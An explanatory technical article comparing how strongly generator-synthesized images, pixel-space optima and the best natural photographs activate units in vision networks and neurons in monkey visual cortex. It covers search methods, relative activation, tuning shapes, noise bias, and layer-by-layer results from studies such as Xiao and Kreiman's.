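# How strongly generator-made images drive network units and visual neurons, compared with pixel-space optima and natural photographs

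## The three kinds of image and how their effect is measured

Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers both study what a single brain cell or a single component of an artificial network responds to by looking for the picture that makes it respond most. In the 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat various images on a screen while recording from its primary visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light in certain positions and orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the newer computer methods, opens with that experiment because the aim is the same. Hubel and Wiesel had to choose their pictures beforehand, but a computer can now construct the picture during the experiment, using each response to decide what to change.

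To make an image that strongly drives a network unit or visual neuron, a program can adjust every pixel freely or use a generator network that has learned to produce images resembling photographs. Researchers can then compare either result with whichever of their real photographs produces the strongest response.

A vision network classifies an image by passing its pixels through layers of arithmetic steps. Each layer is made up of units, and each unit takes in numbers from the layer before and puts out one number, its activation. CaffeNet, a close copy of the well-known network AlexNet, ends in a layer of 1,000 units, one for each category in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. The activation of the "goldfish" unit, for example, is its raw output before the network converts all 1,000 outputs into probabilities. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point out in *Representation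 Understanding via Activation Maximization* that a probability would make a poor target, since it can rise merely because the activations for other categories fall.

A neuron is a living cell, and its response is measured as its firing rate in spikes per second. Electrodes in visual cortex often pick up a small cluster of cells whose spikes experimenters cannot tell apart, and "neuron" here also refers to these recording sites. Saying that a unit or neuron "prefers" an image means only that it responds more strongly to that image than to others.

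### Searching pixel by pixel

Activation maximization is the search for the image x that makes the activation a(x) of a chosen unit as large as possible. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and its simplest form needs little beyond calculus. CaffeNet takes images of 227 by 227 pixels in three colours, so an image is a list of 154,587 numbers. The search starts from random values. A backward pass through the network, much like the one used in training, yields the gradient, which gives for each of those numbers how much a small increase would raise or lower the activation of the goldfish unit. The program then moves every number a little way in the direction that raises it:

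x ← x + ε · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here ε is the size of the step. The program repeats this step many times, changing the image but not the network's weights. Because the unit's response has many local maxima, the search can end at one of the lower ones. A pixel-space optimum is therefore the strongest image that the search found, and a stronger one may exist.

Optimizing pixels directly to activate a "goldfish" unit usually produces noise rather than a recognizable goldfish. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues shows an image optimized this way for CaffeNet's "bell pepper" unit. The image activates the unit strongly and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only a fine-grained pattern with no recognizable object.

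The noise arises partly because hardly any of the possible settings of an image's 154,587 numbers look like photographs. The network was trained only on photographs, so nothing in its training forced the activation to stay low for other images. The gradient also contributes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace some of the noise to pooling and strided convolution, two common operations that shrink the image as it passes through the layers. Each adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back through the network. They do not fully understand the effect, but they connect it with adversarial examples, images that a network misclassifies because of a tiny, often invisible change. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) gives this connection some support, reporting that the patterns appear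 less often in networks that resist adversarial changes. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the method to image-generating diffusion models, still treats the drift toward high-frequency noise as the central failure to guard against.

Researchers have tried many remedies that stay in pixel space, such as blurring the image a little at each step, penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or shifting and rotating the image at random so that only patterns that withstand these changes survive. These remedies make the images easier for people to recognize, but the search no longer maximizes activation alone. Anyone comparing activations therefore needs to know which version of the search produced each image.

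### Searching through a generator

A generator is a trained network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image resembling its training photographs. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, proposed to leave the pixels alone and search over codes. For the goldfish unit, one round goes like this:

1. The program feeds a latent code y into the generator G, which puts out an image G(y).
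2. It feeds that image into CaffeNet and reads off the activation of the goldfish unit.
3. It computes the gradient backward from the unit to the image, and on through the generator to the code.
4. It changes the code a little in the direction that raises the activation, and begins again.

Both networks stay frozen, and the search changes only the code. Changing one entry of the code alters many pixels together, whereas a pixel search adjusts each pixel separately. This makes a code search more likely than a pixel search to produce a whole object and less likely to produce static. However, it can only produce images that the generator can make, a limit called the generator prior.

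In full, Nguyen and colleagues looked for the code y that maximizes

Φ_h(G(y)) − λ‖y‖, with λ = 0.005,

where Φ_h is the activation of the chosen unit h and ‖y‖ is the length of the code taken as a vector. The second term pulls gently toward small codes. They also clipped every entry of the code to the range from 0 to 3σ. To find σ they ran ImageNet's validation photographs through the CaffeNet layer that supplies the generator's codes, and measured how widely each entry varied from one photograph to the next. The lower bound is 0 because that layer never puts out a negative number.

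Clipping shrinks the set of reachable images. An unclipped search can drive some entries to values that photographs hardly ever produce and that the generator was not trained on. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes the same problem in diffusion models, whose latent values mostly lie between −3 and 3. Codes beyond that range decode into oversaturated, overexposed pictures. Clipping excludes such codes, along with any extra activation they might have produced. But each entry is limited separately, so the search may still combine permitted values in a way that no photograph would.

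Nguyen and colleagues reported that clipping improved the images substantially. Their goal was image quality, and they chose the λ, step size and number of steps that gave the best pictures. Activations measured on their published images may therefore be lower than the highest their generator could achieve.

### DeePSiM and BigGAN

The generator in that work belongs to the DeePSiM family, which Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) described in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*. They passed photographs through AlexNet up to a given layer, used that layer's activations as the code, and trained a generator to reconstruct each photograph from its code. Experimenters most often use layer fc6, whose code has 4,096 numbers.

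These generators get their character from how Dosovitskiy and Brox scored the rebuilt images, which was by a weighted sum of three terms. The first compares pixels. Used alone, it leads to blur, because the code does not record exactly where every detail was and the generator averages over the possibilities. The second compares features taken from a layer of a vision network. It keeps edges and textures sharp, but used alone it lets in artefacts, because many unnatural images share the same features as a natural one. The third comes from a discriminator, a network trained alongside the generator to tell its images from real photographs. The generator's score improves when the discriminator mistakes its images for photographs.

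This training matches individual codes to individual photographs and does not constrain the rest of the code space. It does not specify which codes are likely, which is why Nguyen and colleagues set limits by hand. The lack of constraint also makes the generator flexible. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, a study of monkey visual cortex, describes it as more expressive than an ordinary adversarially trained generator, because codes not used in training may produce almost arbitrary arrangements of contours, spots, colours and textures. Most of the generator's images look like patches of texture, and few would pass for a photograph.

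*Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) introduced BigGAN, which was designed to generate convincing pictures of ImageNet's categories. Its generator receives a category label and a list of random numbers, and it is never trained to reconstruct a particular photograph. Its only training signal comes from the discriminator, which also receives the label. Brock and colleagues found that, after training, redrawing any random number that lay too far from zero made individual pictures more realistic but also more alike.

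For their monkey experiments in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used a version of BigGAN that takes a code of 256 numbers. Half of the numbers describe the category, and changing them gradually turns one kind of object into another, through mixtures that have no name. The other half control properties such as pose and size. BigGAN tends to produce a single photorealistic object and does not readily produce an image without an object.

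Wang and Ponce checked these descriptions. On a standard measure of the distance between two collections of images, where lower means more alike, BigGAN's output scored about 10 against ImageNet's photographs and DeePSiM's scored about 197. But when they tried to reproduce arbitrary photographs with each generator, DeePSiM came much closer, while BigGAN's images drifted toward objects whatever the target was. BigGAN is therefore the more realistic of the two, but DeePSiM can produce a wider range of images.

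### Searching without gradients

Computing a gradient requires knowing every weight between the image and the unit. Anyone can download CaffeNet's weights, but nobody has them for a neuron in a monkey, and an experimenter who shows an image gets back only a spike count. For the neuron, steps 1 and 2 of the loop still work, but step 3 does not, so the program has to choose the next codes from scores alone.

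*XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes a loop of this kind built on a genetic algorithm. It begins with 20 random codes. The generator makes an image from each code, each image receives a score, and the algorithm breeds 20 new codes, favouring those that scored well and adding random changes. After 500 generations it has used 10,000 image presentations, which Xiao and Kreiman consider feasible in an ordinary recording experiment. When the scores come from a living neuron, the procedure is called an evolution experiment.

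Wang and Ponce use another algorithm, CMA-ES, which draws codes from a cloud around the current best guess, then moves and reshapes the cloud toward the codes that scored highest. They showed monkeys each image for 100 milliseconds and scored it by the mean firing rate between 50 and 200 milliseconds after it appeared.

Searching without gradients is a considerable handicap. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient of the activation with respect to all 4,096 entries of a DeePSiM code, while one presentation to a monkey yields a single number. A neuron's spike count, unlike a unit's activation, also varies between showings of the same image, so a mediocre image can score well by chance. This is a strong practical reason for using a generator in animals, since searching over 4,096 numbers without gradients is far more manageable than searching over 154,587 pixel values.

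Researchers can also search for images without using a network's gradients. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) evolved images this way, selecting them by the network's own prediction score. Xiao and Kreiman used gradient-free search to prepare for laboratory experiments, with network units in place of neurons. Others instead fit a network to a neuron's recorded responses and follow the gradient of the fitted model.

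### The photograph as a yardstick

Activation scales differ between units, so a value of 10 may be high for one and unremarkable for another. Researchers therefore usually compare a synthesized image with the natural exemplar, the photograph that activates the unit or neuron most strongly among all those tested. Xiao and Kreiman define relative activation as the activation to an image divided by the activation to the best photograph in the reference set. If the best photograph gives 10 and the synthesized image 15, the relative activation is 1.5. They call any image with a relative activation above 1 a super stimulus.

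The ratio depends on how many photographs were searched to find the best one, because adding photographs can only raise the denominator or leave it unchanged. For CaffeNet, Xiao and Kreiman could test all 1,431,167 images in their copy of ImageNet. Researchers can't show an animal that many images, so a super stimulus for a neuron has usually outperformed the best of a much smaller set of photographs.

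The natural exemplar is also an imperfect guide to what a unit prefers. The collection may not contain the most informative picture. Photographs also contain more than one thing, so if a picture of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, Nguyen and colleagues note, it remains unclear whether the mower or the grass is responsible. Synthesized images seemed to avoid both problems, since the search can add whatever raises the activation and need not keep anything else.

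That promise is harder to judge when a generator makes the images. Olah and colleagues warned that a learned prior gives the most photorealistic pictures but may leave it unclear how much of a picture came from the network under study and how much from the prior. Nguyen and colleagues had already tested this concern. For example, a search for an image that excites the goldfish unit might end in a glossy orange shape with fins. A pixel-space optimum that looks like static may excite the unit more than this shape does, and the shape may excite it more than any goldfish photograph in ImageNet. In either case, it would be unclear whether the shape is a faithful picture of what the unit prefers.

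## What a difference in activation can show in principle

The goldfish example left open what we can conclude when one image excites a unit more than another. Some conclusions follow from arithmetic alone and hold for every unit and neuron. Others depend on how the response varies across images, which experimenters seldom know in advance.

### Which maximum can exceed which

Let X be the set of all images of a given size, R the subset that a generator can produce, and D the subset made up of the photographs in a dataset. Write M(X) for the highest activation that any image in X produces in the chosen unit, and define M(R) and M(D) in the same way. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, point out that M(X) exists. Pixel values have fixed upper and lower limits, the activation changes continuously with the image, and a continuous function on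 a closed, bounded set reaches a maximum.

Every image in R also belongs to X, and so does every photograph in D. Therefore

M(X) ≥ M(R) and M(X) ≥ M(D).

No such rule connects R with D, because neither set contains the other. A generator can make countless images that nobody has photographed, and it fails to reproduce many photographs, as BigGAN did when its attempts drifted toward objects. M(R) may therefore be higher or lower than M(D), and even a perfect search could give a relative activation of 1.5 for one unit and 0.7 for another.

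The inequalities hold for true maxima, but not necessarily for the best images that searches find. Suppose a generator image g gives an activation of 14 and the best image found by a pixel-space search gives 12. Since g is also made of pixels, the pixel search could have found it, so that search fell short of the maximum by at least 2. If the pixel search instead finds an image that gives 20, then g is at least 6 below the maximum, but we can't tell why from these numbers alone.

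### Range shortfall and search shortfall

There are two ways for g to lose activation:

M(X) − a(g) = [M(X) − M(R)] + [M(R) − a(g)]

The first bracket is the range shortfall, the activation lost because the generator cannot produce the best image. The second is the search shortfall, the activation lost because the search did not find the best image the generator can produce. Neither can be negative, since R is contained in X and g is in R.

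Suppose M(X) = 20 and a(g) = 14. If the generator's best image would score 19, the range shortfall is 1 and the search shortfall is 5, so a better search would recover most of the loss. If the generator's best image would score only 15, the range shortfall is 5 and the search shortfall is 1, so a better search with that generator could recover at most 1. The experimenter measures 14 in both cases, so can't tell which one holds, and usually doesn't know M(X) either. DiMattina and Zhang (2013), in *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience*, note that without prior knowledge of a neuron, no experiment can conclusively prove that the best stimulus found is the best possible.

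Researchers can at least prove that a search fell short by finding a higher-scoring image from the same generator. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, ran a genetic algorithm and a version of CMA-ES with the same DeePSiM generator. In 12 monkey experiments, firing rates in the last generation averaged 0.908 of the neuron's reference level with CMA-ES and 0.628 with the genetic algorithm, a difference of 44 percent. On network units, with 3,000 images per run, the CMA-ES family's advantage averaged about 66 percent. Both algorithms searched the same R, so range cannot explain these differences. In the monkeys, the genetic algorithm missed at least 31 percent of the activation that CMA-ES showed was possible, and CMA-ES may have missed some too.

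When a photograph outscores g, a researcher using DeePSiM can also feed the photograph's own code to the generator and show the unit the reconstruction. If the reconstruction outscores g too, the search missed a better code. If it doesn't, the search may still have missed some other code that would score higher.

A range shortfall is harder to establish because it means that no image in R scores above a certain level, and nobody can try every setting of 4,096 numbers. The usual evidence is indirect, namely that several searches from different starting points level off at about the same activation, while a photograph or a pixel-space optimum scores well above it.

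Different starting points matter because a unit can have several separate peaks. In their study of level sets (a level set is all the images that give one particular activation), Wang and Ponce examined 60 units in each of six layers of a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial changes. They found a peak for each unit, then searched for images at a chosen lower activation that were as far from that peak as possible, starting some searches from the peak and others from random codes. The random starts led about 1.5 times as far from the peak in a middle layer, and by a larger factor in higher ones. If a search starting at the peak can reach everything connected to it, as they assumed, then the more distant images must belong to different peaks.

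### A unit for which activation measures resemblance

Suppose the search has worked, but g still activates the unit only 60 percent as strongly as the free optimum does. For one simple kind of unit, we can use that percentage to calculate exactly how different the two images are.

Let an "image" be a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and let the unit multiply them by its weights w = (3, 4) and add the results:

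a(x) = w · x = 3x₁ + 4x₂

Doubling both numbers doubles the activation, so a fair comparison fixes the length of the image, √(x₁² + x₂²), at r. In a real image, with pixel values measured from mid-grey, this length corresponds to overall contrast.

The best image of length r points in the same direction as the weights. It is (0.6r, 0.8r), and it scores 1.8r + 3.2r = 5r. Now take a generator that can only produce images on the first axis, where x₂ is always 0. Its best image is (r, 0), which scores 3r. The ratio of the two scores is 0.6. The cosine of the angle between the two images, a standard measure of how similar their patterns are, is also 0.6. This is no accident. For any image of length r,

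w · x = ‖w‖ · ‖x‖ · cos θ = 5r · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the image and the weights. A score of 60 percent therefore means an angle of about 53 degrees, and a score of 99 percent means about 8 degrees.

Even here, the score does not identify the cause of the missing 2r. For the generator limited to the first axis, all of it is range shortfall. A generator that could make every image of length r would also score 3r if its search stopped 53 degrees from the best direction, but then all of the missing 2r would be search shortfall.

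Comparing g with photographs gives even less information about how close g is to the optimum. If the best photograph in the dataset is (0.8r, 0.6r), it scores 4.8r, and the generator's image has a relative activation of 0.63. If the best photograph is (0.96r, −0.28r), it scores 1.76r, and the same generated image becomes a super stimulus with a relative activation of 1.70. In both cases the generated image is 53 degrees away from the optimum. A relative activation above 1 shows that an image activates the unit more than any available photograph does, but the image can still lack the feature with the largest weight, as (r, 0) does.

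### How the link between score and resemblance breaks

If the unit outputs the larger of its two inputs instead of their weighted sum, so that a(x) = max(x₁, x₂), then the images (r, 0) and (0, r) both score r, the highest score possible for an image of length r. These images share no features, and their cosine is 0. A pixel search could return one and a generator search the other, and someone comparing only the scores would wrongly conclude that the generator had reproduced the image from the pixel search. An equal blend of the two with the same length, (0.71r, 0.71r), contains both features but scores only 0.71r.

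Neurons plausibly perform either-or operations too. Complex cells in early visual areas, for example, respond equally well to the same pattern at several positions. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, expect similar operations at many stages of the visual system, and so doubt that a neuron must have a single best image. When they repeated the evolution experiment on the same monkey neuron, the resulting images shared some features and differed in others.

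Other units may have a continuous range of equally good images rather than two separate ones. DiMattina and Zhang call this a ridge, where the response falls off in one direction and stays level along another. Wang and Ponce's study of level sets includes an example from a neuron in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A search guided by the neuron's responses had led to a reddish-pink round object. The images that gave about 80 percent of the maximum response formed a loop around this peak, and along the loop the object's colour moved through the colour wheel while its shape stayed nearly the same. Most of the loops they traced couldn't be described so simply. In a space of 4,096 numbers, the codes that share one activation generally form a surface of 4,095 dimensions, so it's easy to find different images with equal scores.

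The opposite error is also possible, because the score can drop when the pattern hasn't changed. Reducing the contrast of the linear unit's best image to 60 percent gives (0.36r, 0.48r), which scores 3r, the same as the image on the wrong axis. Comparing images of unequal contrast therefore risks mistaking a lower-contrast copy for a distorted one. Many sensory neurons fire more as contrast rises, so DiMattina and Zhang discuss searches that hold constant the total energy of the stimulus, which is the sum of its squared values.

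Contrast needs particular attention with DeePSiM. In their comparison of search algorithms, Wang and Ponce found that lengthening a DeePSiM code mainly raises the picture's contrast, while changing the code's direction changes the pattern. The codes also grew longer throughout a typical search, so some of the rise in activation over an evolution experiment may come from contrast alone. The penalty on long codes that Nguyen and colleagues used could lower a generator image's activation by reducing its contrast, even if its pattern stayed the same.

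Units in real networks fall between the linear unit and these counterexamples. Wang and Ponce measured how far one can move from a peak in different directions before the activation falls to a given level. For middle-layer units, this distance depended heavily on the direction, so a modest drop in activation could accompany a small or a large change in the image. For units in ResNet50's penultimate layer, the farthest image at a given level was on average only 1.77 times as far from the peak as the nearest. They describe these peaks as nearly round, which seems too strong for a factor of 1.77, but near such a peak the activation does give a rough idea of distance. Images belonging to other peaks did not follow the same trend.

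### Peaks and ramps

What it means to "prefer" an image also depends on whether the response has a peak. Researchers call the way a response varies with the stimulus its tuning, and two idealized forms come up again and again. In bell-shaped tuning, the response is highest at one image p and falls off on all sides:

a(x) = A · exp(−‖x − p‖² / 2s²)

Here A is the height of the peak and s its width. In ramp-shaped tuning, the response keeps rising in one direction:

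a(x) = w · x + c

The response of the linear unit above keeps rising as the image moves further in the unit's preferred direction. No single image is therefore preferred, and the search ends only at the limits the experimenter sets. Doubling r doubles the highest score without changing the pattern in the image.

Both forms have support. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* uses the ramp equation for face cells, neurons in the inferotemporal cortex that respond to faces, with x as a list of facial measurements such as the positions of the eyes and the texture of the skin. *Simple and complex cells revisited* explains that, on this account, a cell's response does not change when x moves at right angles to the cell's own direction. It contrasts such cells with neurons that fire selectively for one individual across very different pictures. Salinas (2006), in *How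 behavioral constraints may determine optimal sensory representations*, calculated which tuning curves would best serve the circuits that receive a neuron's output. The mixture of steadily rising and peaked curves depended on what those circuits had to compute.

DiMattina and Zhang report a proof that activation cannot have peaks in one class of networks. The network must have no more units in each layer than in the layer before, each unit's output must always increase with its total input, and the weight matrices must be non-degenerate, which means that no layer's weights can turn a nonzero signal passed back through them into zero. The gradient at the image is then never zero, so some small change to the pixels always raises the activation, and the best image must lie on the boundary of the allowed set. If the only limit is on total energy, the best image has the highest contrast permitted.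 CaffeNet does not meet the conditions, since its first layer outputs 290,400 numbers for 154,587 pixel values, and its units output zero over a range of inputs. The theorem still shows that an "optimal image" can depend as much on the limits placed on the search as on the unit.

A short stretch on the side of a bell-shaped curve also looks like a ramp. In their 2026 monkey experiments, Wang and Ponce saw mostly bells after searches that had strongly raised the firing rate, and more ramps after searches that had not. An observed ramp may therefore be only the side of a bell whose peak is farther away.

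Suppose that photographs of everyday scenes reach at most 10 along a ramp and a synthesized image reaches 15. The relative activation is 1.5, and the image only has more of what already distinguished the best photograph from the rest. Synthesized images normally exceed photographs on a ramp, by an amount that depends on how far the search could go and how widely the photographs vary. For a bell, a relative activation of 1.5 at the peak means that the best photograph lies about 0.9 of the bell's width s from p. That distance may also be unremarkable, because an image can differ from p in thousands of ways and a photograph is unlikely to match p in all of them.

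If a unit's preference is a direction along which its response rises steadily, the image that drives it most strongly shows only one end of that direction. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* looks for both the most and the least exciting images for monkey neurons that respond in a graded way to most stimuli. Much of the strongest image is also undetermined, because changes at right angles to the preferred direction don't affect the response. A generator can add a background, a pose or a whole object there without changing the activation.

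### Supernormal or off-distribution

Long before neural networks, the ethologist Niko Tinbergen found that herring gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, pecked more at a red knitting needle with three white bands than at an accurate model of the parent's head. He used the term "supernormal stimulus" for an exaggerated object that provokes a stronger response than the natural one. Xiao and Kreiman's "super stimulus" is a narrower notion, since it requires only a ratio above 1.

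*Endless forms of sexual selection*, a review of how animals choose mates, gives explanations that closely match the bell and the ramp. An animal that learns to tell a rewarded stimulus from an unrewarded one may show peak shift, responding most to a stimulus that lies beyond the rewarded one, away from the unrewarded one. Or its response may keep rising as the stimulus becomes more extreme. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* reports a weak peak shift in bumblebees, which visited an untrained stimulus on the far side of the rewarded one about as often as the rewarded one itself. A classification network learns from a similar contrast. Training raises the goldfish unit's activation for goldfish and lowers it for everything else, which could well push the unit's strongest response toward pictures more orange and more finned than any real goldfish.

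On this reading, a super stimulus is informative because it exaggerates the features that the unit uses on ordinary images. Ponce and colleagues lean toward this view. Their evolved images looked unrealistic and often drove neurons harder than any photograph they showed. They suggest that these images may lie on tuning axes that extend past anything the animal would normally see.

Alternatively, the image may be uninformative because it is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training or the animal's experience. A high activation may then be an accident of how the unit extrapolates. For example, the static that excites CaffeNet's bell pepper unit doesn't show that the unit's function is to detect static.

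Work on face cells gives some support to this worry in the brain. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) estimated each cell's preferred direction separately from its responses to faces and to other objects, and found that the two directions were uncorrelated. If a cell can prefer one direction for faces and another for everything else, then a synthesized image that is not clearly either might lead the search along a direction that plays no part in recognizing faces. Going too far along a direction may also change what the brain takes the image to be. *fMRI evidence that hyper-caricatured faces activate object-selective cortex* found that extremely exaggerated faces activate cortex that is selective for objects.

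Both readings predict a high activation for the synthesized image, so telling them apart requires the unit's responses to other images. If the synthesized image exaggerates a real preference, photographs that resemble it more should excite the unit more, and the response should climb steadily along a path from an ordinary photograph to the synthesized image. If the image is an accident of extrapolation, a photograph's resemblance to it should predict little about the unit's response, and the response may fall partway along the path before it rises.

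### Why the best of many noisy measurements is too high

Comparing activations assumes that they are measured accurately. A neuron's responses are noisy, so the highest of many measurements tends to overestimate the neuron's true response.

Suppose an experimenter shows a neuron 100 images, once each, and the neuron's true mean rate is 50 spikes per second for every one of them. Each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The average of the 100 measurements will be close to 50. The highest of them will not, because among 100 draws from a normal distribution the largest lies on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The expected maximum is therefore

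50 + 2.5 × 5 = 62.5.

The "best" image appears to beat the average by 25 percent, and there is no best image.

The error grows with the number of images and with the noise. For 10 images the expected maximum is 57.7, and for 1,000 it is 66.2. An evolution experiment that compared the best of 1,000 generated images with the best of 10 photographs would give a relative activation of about 1.15 even if every image had the same true rate. Real noise can be much larger. In their simulations comparing algorithms, Wang and Ponce gave the noise a standard deviation of 20 or 50 percent of the response. At 50 percent, the expected maximum for the 100 identical images would be about 113, more than twice the true rate.

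Noise lowers the true activation that a search reaches, even as it inflates the reported activation. The search keeps the wrong codes when their measurements are high by chance, which adds to the search shortfall. For units in AlexNet's final layer, the version of CMA-ES that Wang and Ponce used in the monkey experiments reached on average 70 percent of the best known activation without noise, and 33 percent at the highest noise level. They could see this decline only because they rescored the images without noise, which is easy for a network but impossible for a neuron.

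The equivalent for a neuron is to show the winning images again. The first measurement of a winner is too high because the experimenter chose the image partly because noise had raised its measured response. The choice didn't depend on the noise in the new measurement, which is as likely to be low as high, so the winner's new average in the example will be about 50. Ponce and colleagues did this for one neuron two days after the evolution experiment. They showed it the top image from each generation again, along with 2,550 photographs, and averaged the responses to 10 to 12 presentations of each.

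Repeating the measurements reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 10 presentations of each of the 100 identical images, the noise in each average falls to about 1.6 and the expected maximum to 54, which is still too high. The bias disappears only if the experimenter picks the best images from one set of measurements and reports their average from another. Both the best photograph and the best generated image need this second measurement. If only the generated image gets one, the photograph's score stays inflated and the relative activation comes out too low.

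## Artificial networks: generator images against the best photographs

Network units respond without noise, and researchers can test them on all of ImageNet, so comparing a generator's images with natural photographs is easiest in networks. The most systematic results date from 2019 and 2020 and come from networks that were standard at the time.

When Nguyen and colleagues introduced the search over latent codes in 2016, they printed activation scores under a few of their pictures but didn't compare the scores systematically. For each category in four easily confused pairs, such as impala and hartebeest, they showed the four training photographs that most activated its unit and, below them, some synthesized images. They wanted to see whether the synthesized images for two categories looked alike because the photographs did. They also reported that a unit's activation had no correlation with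 how recognizable its synthesized image was.

### The goldfish unit

Xiao and Kreiman systematically compared generator images with the best photographs. They ran their genetic algorithm with a DeePSiM generator and kept the best image of the last generation. In their example, CaffeNet's goldfish unit, activation rose quickly and levelled off at about generation 300, after some 6,000 images. The final image activated the unit to 72.42.

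They compared this score with those of two photographs, both of goldfish. The best of 10,000 photographs drawn at random from ImageNet, the same number of images as the search had used, scored 30.67. The best of all 1,431,167 ImageNet photographs scored 40.55. The synthesized image therefore has a relative activation of 72.42 / 40.55, or about 1.79. Dividing by the best score from the random sample instead would give 2.36.

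The unit's true maximum is at least 72.42, so the best photograph in ImageNet reaches at most 56 percent of it. It is unknown how far the synthesized image falls short of that maximum.

ImageNet photographs are a demanding comparison for the goldfish unit because they include the ones CaffeNet was trained on, and that training raised the unit's activation for goldfish photographs in particular. A lucky starting code is unlikely to explain the generated image's higher activation, since searches from other random codes usually ended within about 10 percent of it. Contrast may explain part of the difference, since it tends to rise during a DeePSiM search.

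A super stimulus doesn't have to depict the object. *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), an earlier version of the study, compares two images for CaffeNet's "loudspeaker" unit. The best photograph shows a loudspeaker, while the synthesized image has loudspeaker-like features but no realistic object.

### Results by layer and network

Xiao and Kreiman repeated the experiment on about 100 units in each of four layers of seven networks, or roughly 2,800 units in all. The four layers were an early, a middle and a late layer, plus the output layer. Six networks were trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The seventh, PlacesCNN, has the same architecture as CaffeNet but was trained on photographs of scenes.

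The table gives the p-values for the comparison with the best ImageNet photograph. A small p-value means that an excess this consistent across a layer's units would rarely arise by chance.

| Network | Early | Middle | Late | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| ResNet-v2, 152 layers | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| ResNet-v2, 269 layers | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
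| Inception-v3 | no reliable excess | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Inception-v4 | 0.01 | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | no reliable excess | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | < 10⁻⁹ | < 10⁻⁹ |
| PlacesCNN | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ | < 10⁻⁶ |

The synthesized images drove units more strongly than the best photograph in 26 of the 28 layers, though some units in those layers responded more to a photograph. The p-values don't show how much stronger the responses were. With 100 units, the p-value could be very small if nearly every unit had a relative activation of about 1.1. The study gives each layer's median only as a point on a plot, so the goldfish unit's 1.79 is one example and may not be typical.

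The 2019 version reports that late layers in every network, and middle layers in most, reached higher relative activations than early and output layers. This pattern persisted in CaffeNet with most of the other generators that Xiao and Kreiman tried, which suggests that it didn't arise just because the original generator had learned to rebuild images from a late layer of CaffeNet.

The photographs may explain part of the pattern, though nobody has tested this. A unit in an early convolutional layer responds only to a small patch of the image, and Xiao and Kreiman tested only the unit at the centre, so each photograph supplied one patch. Among more than a million patches, one could be close to the best possible, which would leave a synthesized image little room to do better. Output units respond to the whole image, but ImageNet contains many photographs they were trained to respond to. A unit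 in a middle or late layer has no category of its own, and photographs may combine the features it responds to only by accident.

The two exceptions, the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, fit this account only in part. In both, the synthesized images didn't even reliably beat the best of 10,000 random photographs (p = 0.2 and 0.09). Units in these layers respond to small patches, and perhaps the best of 10,000 patches already drives them close to their maximum. The generator may also be unable to draw the fine patterns they respond to, or the search may have missed those patterns. Small patches can't be the whole explanation, because CaffeNet's early layer also responds to them and there the synthesized images did beat the photographs.

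The generator had learned from CaffeNet's features, which could have given it an advantage on CaffeNet, so results for other networks are an important check. Nguyen and colleagues had found that their images looked best for CaffeNet and were less clear for networks with different architectures, with ResNet the worst of the three they compared. Xiao and Kreiman's images still activated units more strongly than the best photograph in all eight ResNet layers. A less clear image for a ResNet therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the generator has failed to find images that strongly activate its units.

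The generator was trained on ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, yet it also produced super stimuli in all four layers of PlacesCNN, a network trained on scenes. A generator trained on scene photographs worked about as well on both networks. But the comparison photographs for PlacesCNN came from ImageNet, which may contain few good examples for a unit that detects a kind of landscape. Such a unit's relative activation is probably higher than it would be against a comparable collection of scenes.

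### How the natural maximum grows with the sample

Xiao and Kreiman drew random samples of different sizes from ImageNet and recorded the highest activation in each. The highest activation rose slowly with sample size, at a nearly logarithmic rate, so each tenfold increase in the sample raised it by roughly the same amount. It rose because larger samples contain photographs that activate the units more strongly, not because of noise.

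The goldfish unit's scores give a rough idea of the rate. Going from 10,000 photographs to 1,431,167 multiplies the sample by 143, or 2.16 powers of ten, and raises the best score by 9.88. That is about 4.6 for every tenfold increase. If the same line also holds for smaller samples, the relative activation of the synthesized image depends on the sample as follows:

| Photographs searched | Highest activation | Relative activation of the synthesized image |
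|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 21.5 (estimated) | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | about 26.1 (estimated) | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 30.67 (measured) | 2.4 |
| 1,431,167 | 40.55 (measured) | 1.8 |

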